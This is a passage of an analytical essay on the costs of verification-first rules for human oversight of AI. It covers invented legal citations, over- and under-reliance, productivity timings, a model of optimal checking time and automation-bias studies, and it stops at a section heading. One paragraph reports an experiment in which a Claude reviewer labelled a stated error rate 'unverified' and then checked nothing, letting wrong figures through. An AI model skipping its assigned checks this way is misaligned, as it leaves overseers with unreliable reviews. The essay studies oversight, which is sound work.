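# Costs of verification-first norms for oversight of AI by humans

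## What a verification-first rule asks of an overseer

A verification-first norm requires people to distrust an AI system's output, or hold it back, until a person has checked it, regardless of the output's source, the stakes or the system's track record. The person who checks it, called an overseer, is responsible for accepting, correcting or stopping what the system produces or does. The output may be a draft letter, a diagnosis, a model's explanation of its own answer, or a command that an AI agent (software that carries out a task over many steps) is about to run. It may also be an evaluation report, in which a laboratory or an outside tester states how a model performed on tests of ability or safety.

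Suppose a reviewer on a housing charity's legal team arrives to find 100 AI-drafted letters in her queue and a notice from her manager that nobody is to trust a draft until someone has checked it. If she worked seven and a half hours without a break, she would have four and a half minutes for each letter. The rule is the same for letters that cite case law and letters that only confirm an appointment. By the end of the day she has dealt with sixty. The other forty become part of tomorrow's review burden, meaning the share of output that a person must still check, or the hours needed to check it.

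### Three demands in one slogan

The manager's notice conflates a duty to check before use, an attitude of disbelief, and a requirement for prior approval. The reviewer could comply with any one of these and ignore the other two.

A verification-first rule asks an overseer to check an AI's work, which she can do without having a low opinion of the machine. A solicitor checking a letter drafted by AI, for example, opens the statute, looks up the case and compares it with the letter. *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), an English High Court judgment on invented citations, likened the duty to check AI research to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. A solicitor usually expects a good trainee's memo to be sound but checks it anyway, and doing the same with an AI's work is enough to satisfy the rule.

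Disbelief is an expectation, and the overseer can hold it all day without checking anything. She might discard every letter with an awkward phrase, retype them all from scratch, or get tired at four o'clock and send out the last dozen with a bad feeling. The slogan in Thomson Reuters' *From ‘trust but verify’ to ‘do not trust until verified’* is, on its face, about attitude, but most of what the company recommends is procedure: mandatory review, fact-checking of citations, and records of the verification. The company also concedes that checking every AI-generated assertion by hand is unrealistic at scale. That concession is convenient for a company that sells lawyers AI tools, including checking features, but the four and a half minutes support it.

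Prior approval means that no output is released or run until a person permits it. With AI agents, it takes the form of an approval prompt, a request that a person permit one action before the agent carries it out. The person can grant permission with a single click, without checking anything. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (November 2026) describes a Delaware brief that contained AI-invented authorities. A magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached professional rules and sanctioned two of them. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

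A whole organisation can also come to defer to an automated system. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but in practice frequently followed the tool's score. The EDPS concludes that when a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

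A lawyer who researches alone with a chatbot and looks up every case has checked everything, but nobody has approved anything. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job. This list helps explain why checking and approval can occur separately. An approval button gives an overseer power, but neither the button nor a suspicious frame of mind provides knowledge of the situation.

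### Where the rule comes from

The English judgment covered two cases. In the housing claim it is named after, a barrister's written grounds cited five authorities that do not exist, one of which carried the reference number of a dispute about a charity's business rates. She denied using generative AI, and the judges never got a coherent account of where the cases came from. The other case was an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank. Of the 45 citations given to the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist, and one invented decision carried the name of the judge dealing with the application. The client had used public AI tools, among other sources, and his solicitor relied on the research without verifying it.

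In both cases nobody made the necessary check, and distrust of AI would not obviously have led anyone to make it. The law centre that instructed the barrister did not routinely check counsel's citations, and it had not occurred to the staff that she would rely on cases that did not exist. People can follow a rule to distrust AI output only if they know they are reading AI output. The centre's head has since told his colleagues to check every citation from any counsel, a duty that does not depend on any view about AI.

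The High Court imposed much the same duty on all lawyers who use AI for research or rely on someone else's AI research. They must check it against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. In *Responsible Legal Augmentation*, Abbasi (2025) reads this as a middle path between banning the tools and endorsing them, since lawyers may use them but must verify the output. He also highlights the judges' response to a less demanding precaution, one of several suggested by a tribunal, of telling the AI tool not to answer when unsure. The judges did not think this materially reduced the risk, and called checking the output the "critical safeguard".

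Professional bodies had been issuing warnings for more than a year by then, and these addressed both conduct and attitude. In January 2024 the Bar Council, which represents barristers, told its members not to take AI outputs "on trust and certainly not at face value", and in the same passage told them to verify outputs and maintain proper checking procedures. The judges said that publishing such guidance is insufficient on its own, and called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures.

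The number of cases explains the urgency. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court matters involving AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at an estimated 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) put it at 1,600 examples. Some courts now require verification in their rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an American rule change, No. SC2026-0673, under which filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist and "are accurately cited".

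Outside the law, the call for verification is broader and vaguer. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The “Doubt and Cross-Validate” Protocol* (2026), wants everyone from heads of state to people asking a chatbot for personal advice to let doubt and cross-checking guide their dealings with AI. He would treat AI like an exceptionally capable junior analyst, a milder stance than his title suggests, and he asks for active human verification where speed is not critical and the stakes are high. He also warns that zero trust without technical literacy "produces paralysis".

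European legislators took a different approach. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026 according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or override an output and to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. The article has no equivalent clause about people who reject sound output. It also requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks", which is hard to reconcile with a rule that applies whatever the stakes.

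The article requires verification before action in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these requirements is binding yet. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, the start date has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, sets 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems meant for public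 authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

### Four ways a review can end

A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong output (over-reliance) or by rejecting or ignoring a right one (under-reliance).

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfake videos and judging the truth of headlines. The AI systems were right 77% of the time. The averages in the study work out at roughly these counts for 100 outputs:

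| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 63 (sound work used) | 14 (under-reliance) | 77 |
| Output is wrong | 13 (over-reliance) | 10 (error caught) | 23 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The table's counts are based on what people did when they disagreed with the AI. In 21 of 100 cases, the AI was right and the person had been wrong, and people switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time. In another 13, the AI was wrong and the person had been right, and people kept their own answer 80% of the time. The table counts every agreement as an acceptance. These were yes-or-no judgments, so a queue of letters would give different numbers, but the table's layout would be the same.

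The bottom row holds the outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. Their share of all outputs, here 23 in 100, is the error rate, and it varies a great deal with the tool and the task. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article in which Varun Magesh and colleagues found invented or false material at rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering. Newer tools may do better or worse. An escaped error is a wrong output that passes review and then gets used, and there are up to 13 of them here.

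Two quantities describe the reviewer, separately from the AI. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a reviewer tells right outputs from wrong ones. In the table people accepted 82% of the right outputs and 57% of the wrong ones; the wider that gap, the better the discrimination, and a reviewer who accepted both kinds at the same rate would have none. Response bias, written c, is the general leaning towards accepting or rejecting, whatever the output's quality. Positive values mean a leaning to reject. The terms come from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where the overseers are themselves language models, has a handy gloss: d′ is how far apart flawed and sound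 work look, and c is where the overseer draws the line between them. (Its sign for c runs the other way, so a reader comparing studies has to check.)

Response bias also depends on which outputs one counts. Reviewers accepted 76 of all 100 outputs, which makes them look credulous. The same reviewers seem stubborn in the cases where they had disagreed with the AI, since they adopted only about a third of its correct answers and a fifth of its wrong ones. Berger and colleagues measure response bias on these disagreements and describe people as conservative about taking advice.

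A single accuracy score hides all this. Someone who rejected all 100 outputs would let no errors through, but would also discard 77 sound pieces of work and show no ability to tell good from bad. Someone who accepted everything would let 23 errors through and still decide 77 cases correctly, against 73 for the people in the table. That comparison treats accepting an error and rejecting sound work as equally bad, which they plainly aren't for a court filing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of accuracy and of agreement with the AI also don't show whether a design has changed how much evidence people want before they decide.

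The legal sources mostly cover one cell of the table, wrong output that someone relied on. An invented case that reaches a judge leads to a ruling, perhaps a fine, and an entry in Charlotin's database, but nobody records the sound drafts that wary lawyers throw away. So the 1,600 examples are good evidence that over-reliance happens and is embarrassing, but they can't show how common it is or how much good work people discard. If 77% of the forty letters left in the reviewer's queue are right, about 31 sound letters are also going unused tonight, which for the tenants waiting is the same as having them rejected.

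Automation bias and alert fatigue both affect how an overseer treats outputs. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion instead of searching for evidence oneself. In an older definition that Sterz and colleagues quote, the system's output serves "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to warnings or requests after most earlier ones have needed no action. For example, an overseer who has clicked through thirty harmless approval prompts may well click through a harmful one next.

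Automation bias is the main reason for a verification-first rule, and alert fatigue is one of the rule's possible effects. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the most demanding goal of oversight as intervening when outputs are wrong while trusting AI that works well, and they warn that overseers can add errors of their own. The three demands in the manager's notice should affect that goal differently. A real check takes hours, but it gives the reviewer new evidence, which could help her tell good outputs from bad and reduce both kinds of mistake. Disbelief alone gives her no evidence and only changes her threshold for accepting outputs, which should reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Prior approval gives her an opportunity to check, but it also creates a queue. Any particular rule should therefore be judged by which of the four counts it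 changes, how many hours it takes, and how much sound work it delays or discards.

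## Estimating what checking costs and when it pays

Time spent checking an AI's output reduces the time the AI saves. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that the net value for lawyers is often negligible, because each gain in efficiency from AI correspondingly increases the need to verify its output by hand. Lawyers need to check because AI models have no understanding of whether their output is accurate, users can't see how a model reached its answer, and lawyers are responsible for every word they file. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, a summary for general readers, Yuvaraj calls the claim a hypothesis. He also suggests that the problem will last, because AI's mistakes harm clients more as people come to trust it more.

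A practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, criticizes the argument it answers for offering no new data and no time-and-motion analysis, though the practitioner didn't time anyone either. The practitioner points out that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a passable draft is quicker than starting from a blank page, even with the checking included. A reader commented that an invented case can take longer to check than a real one, because the person looking for it will never find it and has to decide when to give up.

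The practitioner also objects that the evidence on invented cases is out of date. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) covers eight generations of ChatGPT and finds no consistent fall in the rate of invented legal citations, while courts face more filings with more citations in each. However, ChatGPT is the kind of general-purpose tool that the practitioner thinks it negligent to use for legal research. Software can do some of the checking. The best system in the study scored 68.8% on F1, a measure that combines the share of planted errors a system finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The hardest errors to detect were misdescriptions of real cases. These results all count errors, but the dispute is about how long checking takes.

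### Timing people with and without AI

The best-known timings come from software. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, had 16 developers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

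The researchers also labelled screen recordings in ten-second steps, which gives a rare direct measurement of time spent checking. Developers who could use AI spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. If a task takes 100 minutes unaided and 119 with AI, 9% of the time with AI is about 11 minutes, more than half of the 19-minute difference. This doesn't show that checking caused the slowdown, because the developers also spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time prompting, waiting and idling.

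Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalyzed METR's public data. Lijo is an independent researcher who also builds AI software, and he prepared the paper with substantial help from an AI model. He reproduced the 19% slowdown exactly, but that figure describes the typical ratio between times with and without AI. Total hours rose by 24%, or by 34% without adjusting for the slightly harder tasks that chance had put in the AI group. He also found that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the 246 tasks. The range is so wide because each task was done only once, either with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. AI could therefore have saved time on most of the tasks despite the average slowdown of 19%.

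Those developers were using the tools of early 2025, so the result is out of date. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for developers returning from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both intervals include zero. METR calls the data unreliable, mainly because people who like AI had become hard to recruit for a study that would take it away half the time. Between 30% and 50% of the developers admitted to withholding some tasks. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand. The true saving is therefore probably larger. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published at the end of November, compared two Anthropic models on a single programming job. People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6. This suggests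 that a better model still saves human time, but the pilot had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much of the time AI saves is lost to checking.

### The gap between fast drafts and finished work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a study from OpenAI, put a figure on review in 44 occupations. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do each of 220 tasks themselves. GPT-5, a model since superseded, produced drafts 90 times faster, in about four and a half minutes, and an expert then took 109 minutes to assess one. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the human expert's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes every other draft from scratch, the expected time per task is

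4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

The job then gets done 1.12 times faster than without AI. Asking for new drafts until one passes raises this to 1.39.

Most of the drop from a 90-fold speedup to a 1.12-fold one comes from redoing failed drafts. But as Lijo points out, even if every draft passed, the expert would still spend 113.5 minutes waiting and reading, so this workflow can't be more than about 3.6 times faster until review gets quicker. By the same formula, reviewing drafts saves time only if more than about 28% of them pass (113.5/404). Graders preferred the drafts of GPT-4o, an older model, in only 12.5% of cases, so an expert who used it would have been slower than one who ignored it, even though it wrote drafts 327 times faster than an expert.

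The 1.12 figure probably understates the speed-up from GPT-5. When other experts rated a sample of its losing drafts, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and most of the rest were for drafts that were usable but weaker than the human's. If only the bad and catastrophic drafts needed redoing, the same formula would give a speed-up of about 2.2. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time somebody would have spent reviewing the human's work. As the practitioner in Slaw argues, only the additional checking counts against AI. But the calculation also favors GPT-5 in two ways. It assumes that 109 minutes of review catches every mistake, and it ignores the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which made up roughly 3% of the failures.

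Review can be a bottleneck for whole companies too. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. AI agents increased lines of code by 30% and submissions for review by 23%. Completed work did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of code needed revision. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* finds a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Autonomous agents increased saved changes by 180% but releases by only 30%. The firms may have needed the extra review, given how many more revisions it produced, and neither study shows that it was wasted.

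Elsewhere, people seem to accept many AI outputs with little checking. In a 2026 survey of American adults by Epoch AI, a research group, workers said they had used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and had heavily reworked or redone 5%. These percentages don't measure checking, so the workers may have read the 66% carefully before using them.

A short completion time can mean that nobody checked the work. Lijo opens his paper with Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who tried shaving with two razors at once, saved 44 seconds and then lost two minutes bandaging his throat. His modern example is an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it. Unaided consultants took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it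 right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred people. Dividing the time saved by the increase in the error rate, Lijo concludes that AI saved time overall on this task only if somebody could catch and undo a wrong answer with less than about 47 minutes' work.

### How long a check is worth

To work out how much checking is worth doing, Lijo treats it as a search. A draft contains an error with probability q, the error rate. If there is an error, a reviewer who reads for V minutes finds it with probability

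1 − exp(−V/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The formula comes from US Navy research of the 1940s on searching at sea, and it describes someone who looks steadily with no idea where the thing is. With κ at 5 minutes, five minutes of reading finds 63% of errors, and ten minutes finds 86%.

An error that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. One that she misses costs c minutes later on, for whoever has to deal with it. (This c has nothing to do with the c that stands for response bias.) The expected cost of a V-minute check, in minutes, is therefore

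V + q × [R × (1 − exp(−V/κ)) + c × exp(−V/κ)].

One more minute of reading always costs a minute. In return it brings some chance of finding an error now and so of paying R instead of c. That return is largest at the very start, when it is q(c − R)/κ minutes for each minute of reading, and it shrinks as she goes on, because the longer she has read without finding anything, the less likely it is that there is anything left to find. If the return is below one minute at the start, she shouldn't begin. Checking pays only when the error rate is above

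q† = κ/(c − R).

Above that threshold she should read until the return has fallen to exactly one minute per minute, which happens at

V = κ ln(q/q†).

Suppose that an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and, if it escapes, 600 minutes to sort out. Then q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 5% of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is 5 × ln(5.9), or about 8.9 minutes. That check finds 83% of the errors and avoids an average of 24.5 minutes of later work per draft, so it is worth doing. At an error rate of 0.1%, the same check avoids only about half a minute of later work per draft.

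A verification-first rule that ignores the error rate sets the same checking time for every draft. The table compares a fixed 8.9 minutes with the best checking time at several error rates, using the same time estimates. Gains are the average minutes saved per draft compared with not checking.

| Error rate | Best checking time (minutes) | Net gain from the best check | Net gain from a flat 8.9-minute check |
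|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | −8.4 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 10% | 12.3 | 41.7 | 40.1 |
| 30% | 17.8 | 154 | 138 |

The flat check does surprisingly well at error rates between 2% and 10%, where it comes within two minutes of the best choice. That makes it a reasonable option for someone who doesn't know the error rate. Below about 1.8%, it takes more time than it saves, with a net loss of about 4 minutes per draft at 1% and nearly the whole checking time at 0.1%.

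The formula implies that while the model's error rate is above the threshold, a reviewer who reads for the optimal time lets errors through at a constant rate q† (here 0.85%). If the model improves, she reads for less time, so the work is finished sooner but has the same rate of errors. Fewer errors get through only if the model becomes good enough that she should stop checking, or if something makes errors easier to find, such as links to sources.

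Yuvaraj's paradox depends heavily on κ. In this model, checking time grows much more slowly than the stakes, whereas he expects the two to grow in step. At a 5% error rate, the best check takes 8.9 minutes if an escaped error loses 600 minutes, and 20.5 minutes if it loses 6,000. Even the longer check saves plenty of time for a lawyer who would need 90 minutes to write the document herself, but not for one who would need 15. But errors could plausibly take 30 minutes to find if she is looking for a case that may not exist, or reading a long judgment to see whether the draft describes it fairly. At the higher stakes, the best check would then take 69 minutes, which is most of the time she would need to write the document. So he may be right about legal research but wrong about, say, letters confirming appointments.

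Factories had a similar rule long before. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised manufacturers, described it in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). The rule divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of letting a defective part into the finished product. If the average share of defective parts is above that ratio, the factory should inspect every part, and if it is below, none. The rule assumes a stable process and treats inspection as a single act that settles whether a part is defective, whereas someone reading a draft can stop at any point. Lijo's threshold has the same form, with c − R in place of the cost of letting a defective part through. Under either rule, always checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above the threshold.

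### Being wrong in the paranoid direction

The strongest support for scepticism in this model is that a reviewer loses more time by underestimating the error rate than by overestimating it. Lijo advises anyone who has to be mistaken about a model to "be wrong in the paranoid direction". If 10% of drafts contain an error and the reviewer believes 1% do, she reads each draft for under a minute instead of the optimal 12.3 minutes. This saves her about 12 minutes of work per draft, including the repairs she never has to make. But errors now escape at 8.5%, ten times the rate at the optimal reading time, and the extra ones add an average of 46 minutes per draft later. The overall loss is about 33.5 minutes per draft. If she instead overestimates the error rate tenfold, and so assumes that every draft is wrong, she reads for nearly 24 minutes, catches a few more errors, and loses about 7 minutes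 per draft overall.

The advice holds only for some error rates. The 33.5-minute figure applies only when the true error rate is above about 8.5%. At 5%, a reviewer who believes the rate is ten times lower doesn't check at all and loses 15.6 minutes a draft. She would lose 10 minutes by assuming that every draft is wrong, so distrust is still the smaller mistake. At 0.1%, she would lose 23 minutes a draft by making that assumption and nothing by not checking. If those were her only two options, distrust would be better whenever the error rate was above about 4%.

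Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers. One Claude model checked short financial briefs written by another, using company filings that gave the exact answers. The reviewer's instructions counted each lookup in the filings as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time on average when the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%, which is Deming's ratio. The reviewer mostly followed Deming's rule. When told the error rate was 2%, it checked nothing three times out of four, and at 10% or more it checked every line.

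In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts had a wrong figure in them. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the 40. Using the times given in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later. Lijo then told the reviewer to treat claims about track records as unverified. In 26 of 40 cases, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. This is a clear example of disbelief without checking, though the study covers one AI model on one kind of task, and Lijo says it shows nothing directly about people.

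### Where the sums stop working

In the model, the reviewer has enough time for each check. The housing charity's reviewer has only 4.5 minutes for each letter, rather than 8.9. At κ = 5, the shorter check finds 59% of errors, while the longer one would find 83%. When time is short, spending a minute on one letter means missing the errors that minute would have found in the next, so dividing a fixed number of hours among outputs requires a different calculation.

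It also assumes that she checks the hundredth letter as effectively as the first. If tiredness doubles the time she needs to find an error, an 8.9-minute check also finds only 59% of errors. Loss of attention is one of the main worries about human review.

The model's reviewer never rejects a sound draft, which is a more serious omission when judging a rule of distrust. Excessive suspicion wastes only her reading time, so the loss looks small, at 7 minutes. If a suspicious reviewer also discarded one sound draft in ten and spent 90 minutes writing each replacement from scratch, she would lose about 8 more minutes per draft at an error rate of 10%, more than doubling her loss. Over-trust would still be the worse mistake in that example, but by much less.

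The exact formulas also depend on the shape of the search curve. When Lijo tried other shapes, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm. But in all 12 of his comparisons, a reviewer who trusted too much let through at least as many errors as one who assumed the right error rate, and in 11 of them she was faster but let through more. The direction of his result is therefore more reliable than his estimates of checking time in minutes.

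### What it takes to stop

The estimate depends most on the assumption that the reviewer knows the error rate. Usually she doesn't, and her own impression is a poor substitute. Developers in METR's study misjudged their speed by about 40 percentage points. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the consequences for a lawyer. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 lets her verify less if earlier testing of a tool gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Without such a test, she must check everything or accept a significant risk. Tools that do well on one legal task may fail on another in ways she can't see, and models change, sometimes under the same name.

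Establishing that a model is safe enough to stop checking takes a lot of time. If a model's error rate is q, the chance that k drafts are all free of errors is (1 − q) to the power k. Lijo calculates that to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, the threshold in the worked example, somebody must audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. The audits must be thorough. Spending 20 minutes on each would find 98% of errors at κ = 5 and take 117 hours in total. A model that errs in 0.5% of drafts is already safe enough to leave unchecked on these numbers, but it has only a 17% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error.

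Lower-stakes work needs fewer audits. In Lijo's experiment, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%, and about 67 error-free drafts would have been enough to show that it was lower. The model that wrote the briefs made no errors in 140 of them, which puts its error rate below 2.1% at the same level of confidence. A reviewer with no information about that model checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing. Drafting plus review cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long. Lijo writes that the review could have been skipped at those stakes, but only because someone had counted the errors.

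An organisation with a verification-first rule already does much of the work this counting requires, because its reviewers read every draft. The extra work is reading some drafts more thoroughly and writing down the findings. But if the rule requires the same check whatever the system's track record, nobody can act on the count, even after 352 clean drafts.

### Whose minutes

Lijo's formula treats the c minutes the same whoever spends them, though it matters a good deal to the reviewer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. She weighs the benefit of success and the loss from failure against her own effort, and her institution weighs all three differently. In one example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and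 26 to the institution, which also gives her effort only 30% of the weight she does. If her abilities at checking and at doing the task herself are both set to one half, her best choice works out at about two-thirds of the maximum checking effort, while the institution would want the maximum.

The same thing happens with the charity's letters. An escaped error causes a loss of 600 minutes in all, but suppose that only 60 of them fall on the reviewer and the rest fall on colleagues and tenants. Her own threshold for checking is then an error rate of 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. At an error rate of 5%, the charity wants her to read each letter for 8.9 minutes, but her own best choice is not to check at all, even if she isn't lazy, tired or too trusting of the AI. The mismatch can also run the other way. A lawyer who risks a fine and bad press for citing one invented case may check for far longer than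 her client would want to pay for.

Huang and colleagues also prove that such choices change abruptly. The worker's payoff rises or falls in proportion to how much she delegates, so her best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, and a small difference in ability can move her from delegating with checks to delegating without them. When AI arrives, people who are good at checking become more valuable to the institution, while some who are less good at it become less valuable, even if the AI raises the basic success rate. A better AI can make matters worse for some of them by making it reasonable to check less. The argument is theoretical, and the size of the effect in any real office is unknown, but it gives managers a reason to look at more than attitudes. A notice telling staff to distrust AI doesn't change the reviewer's 60 minutes, whereas setting aside time for checking, or adding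 a spot check that sends some missed errors back to her, would change her incentives.

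## Keeping reviewers from accepting wrong outputs

The best argument for a verification-first rule is that people follow wrong advice from machines even when better evidence is in front of them. The experiments that began this research used a simple flight simulator. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes 80 students who each kept a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced when something needed a response. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction about six more.

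Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid and had to watch for everything themselves. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. They didn't have great faith in the aid, either. It was right 94% of the time, and their average guess was about 82%. That is awkward for anyone who hopes that disbelief will prevent over-reliance, since these students already thought the aid less reliable than it was and followed it anyway. (Whether the more suspicious students made fewer errors is unclear, because the report's table and its text point in opposite directions.)

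*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) states that people without an automated aid outperformed people with one. That is true of the six events the aid failed to announce. But over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 and those without it to about 84, because the aid was right so often. A good remedy for over-reliance would have to keep those five extra correct responses.

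### Trained people do it too

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

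| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These enormous differences overstate the harm from wrong advice because they are measured against right advice, not against no advice. Part of each gap is the help that right suggestions gave. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI system was simulated and its error rate was high.

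In a smaller experiment, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. Of the cancers that the tool missed, readers found a median of 71% alone and 39% with the tool. When the tool raised false alarms on healthy cases, readers still cleared more of those cases than they had alone. False alarms can mislead inexperienced readers, though. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable when working alone, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had marked a false aneurysm. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.

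The evidence on language models is newer and thinner. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians were biased towards a language model's diagnoses even when it was wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that Biro and colleagues (2025) had planted in them. Under Lijo's search formula, a reviewer would catch that share by reading for 0.3 to 0.4 of the average time it takes to find an error. For the housing charity's reviewer, who needs five minutes on average, that is a minute and a half to two minutes per letter.

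Some of those errors were omissions, which are hard to catch. *From Process to Evidence* points out that a reviewer can find a missing authority or fact only by redoing the work, because nothing in the draft shows that it is missing. But Biro's physicians caught plain factual errors at about the same low rate, so the difficulty of spotting omissions can't be the whole explanation. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, blame the models' prose, which is equally fluent and confident whether the content is right or wrong. That explanation is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly.

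In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, had low confidence, and showed them its two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. People's accuracy on the 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, roughly level with the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006), and 5.3 points where it was wrong, which could easily be chance (p = 0.213).

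Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but the evidence doesn't fully support that. People didn't get worse on the questions the model got wrong, and with only about 76 of those questions, a real gain of five points could easily miss statistical significance. But about two-thirds of the overall improvement came from questions the model got right, which is little use to an overseer whose job is to catch its mistakes. The raters were members of the public, and some of the questions were at graduate level or beyond, so many raters may have been unable to catch the mistakes.

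### What an order to verify changes

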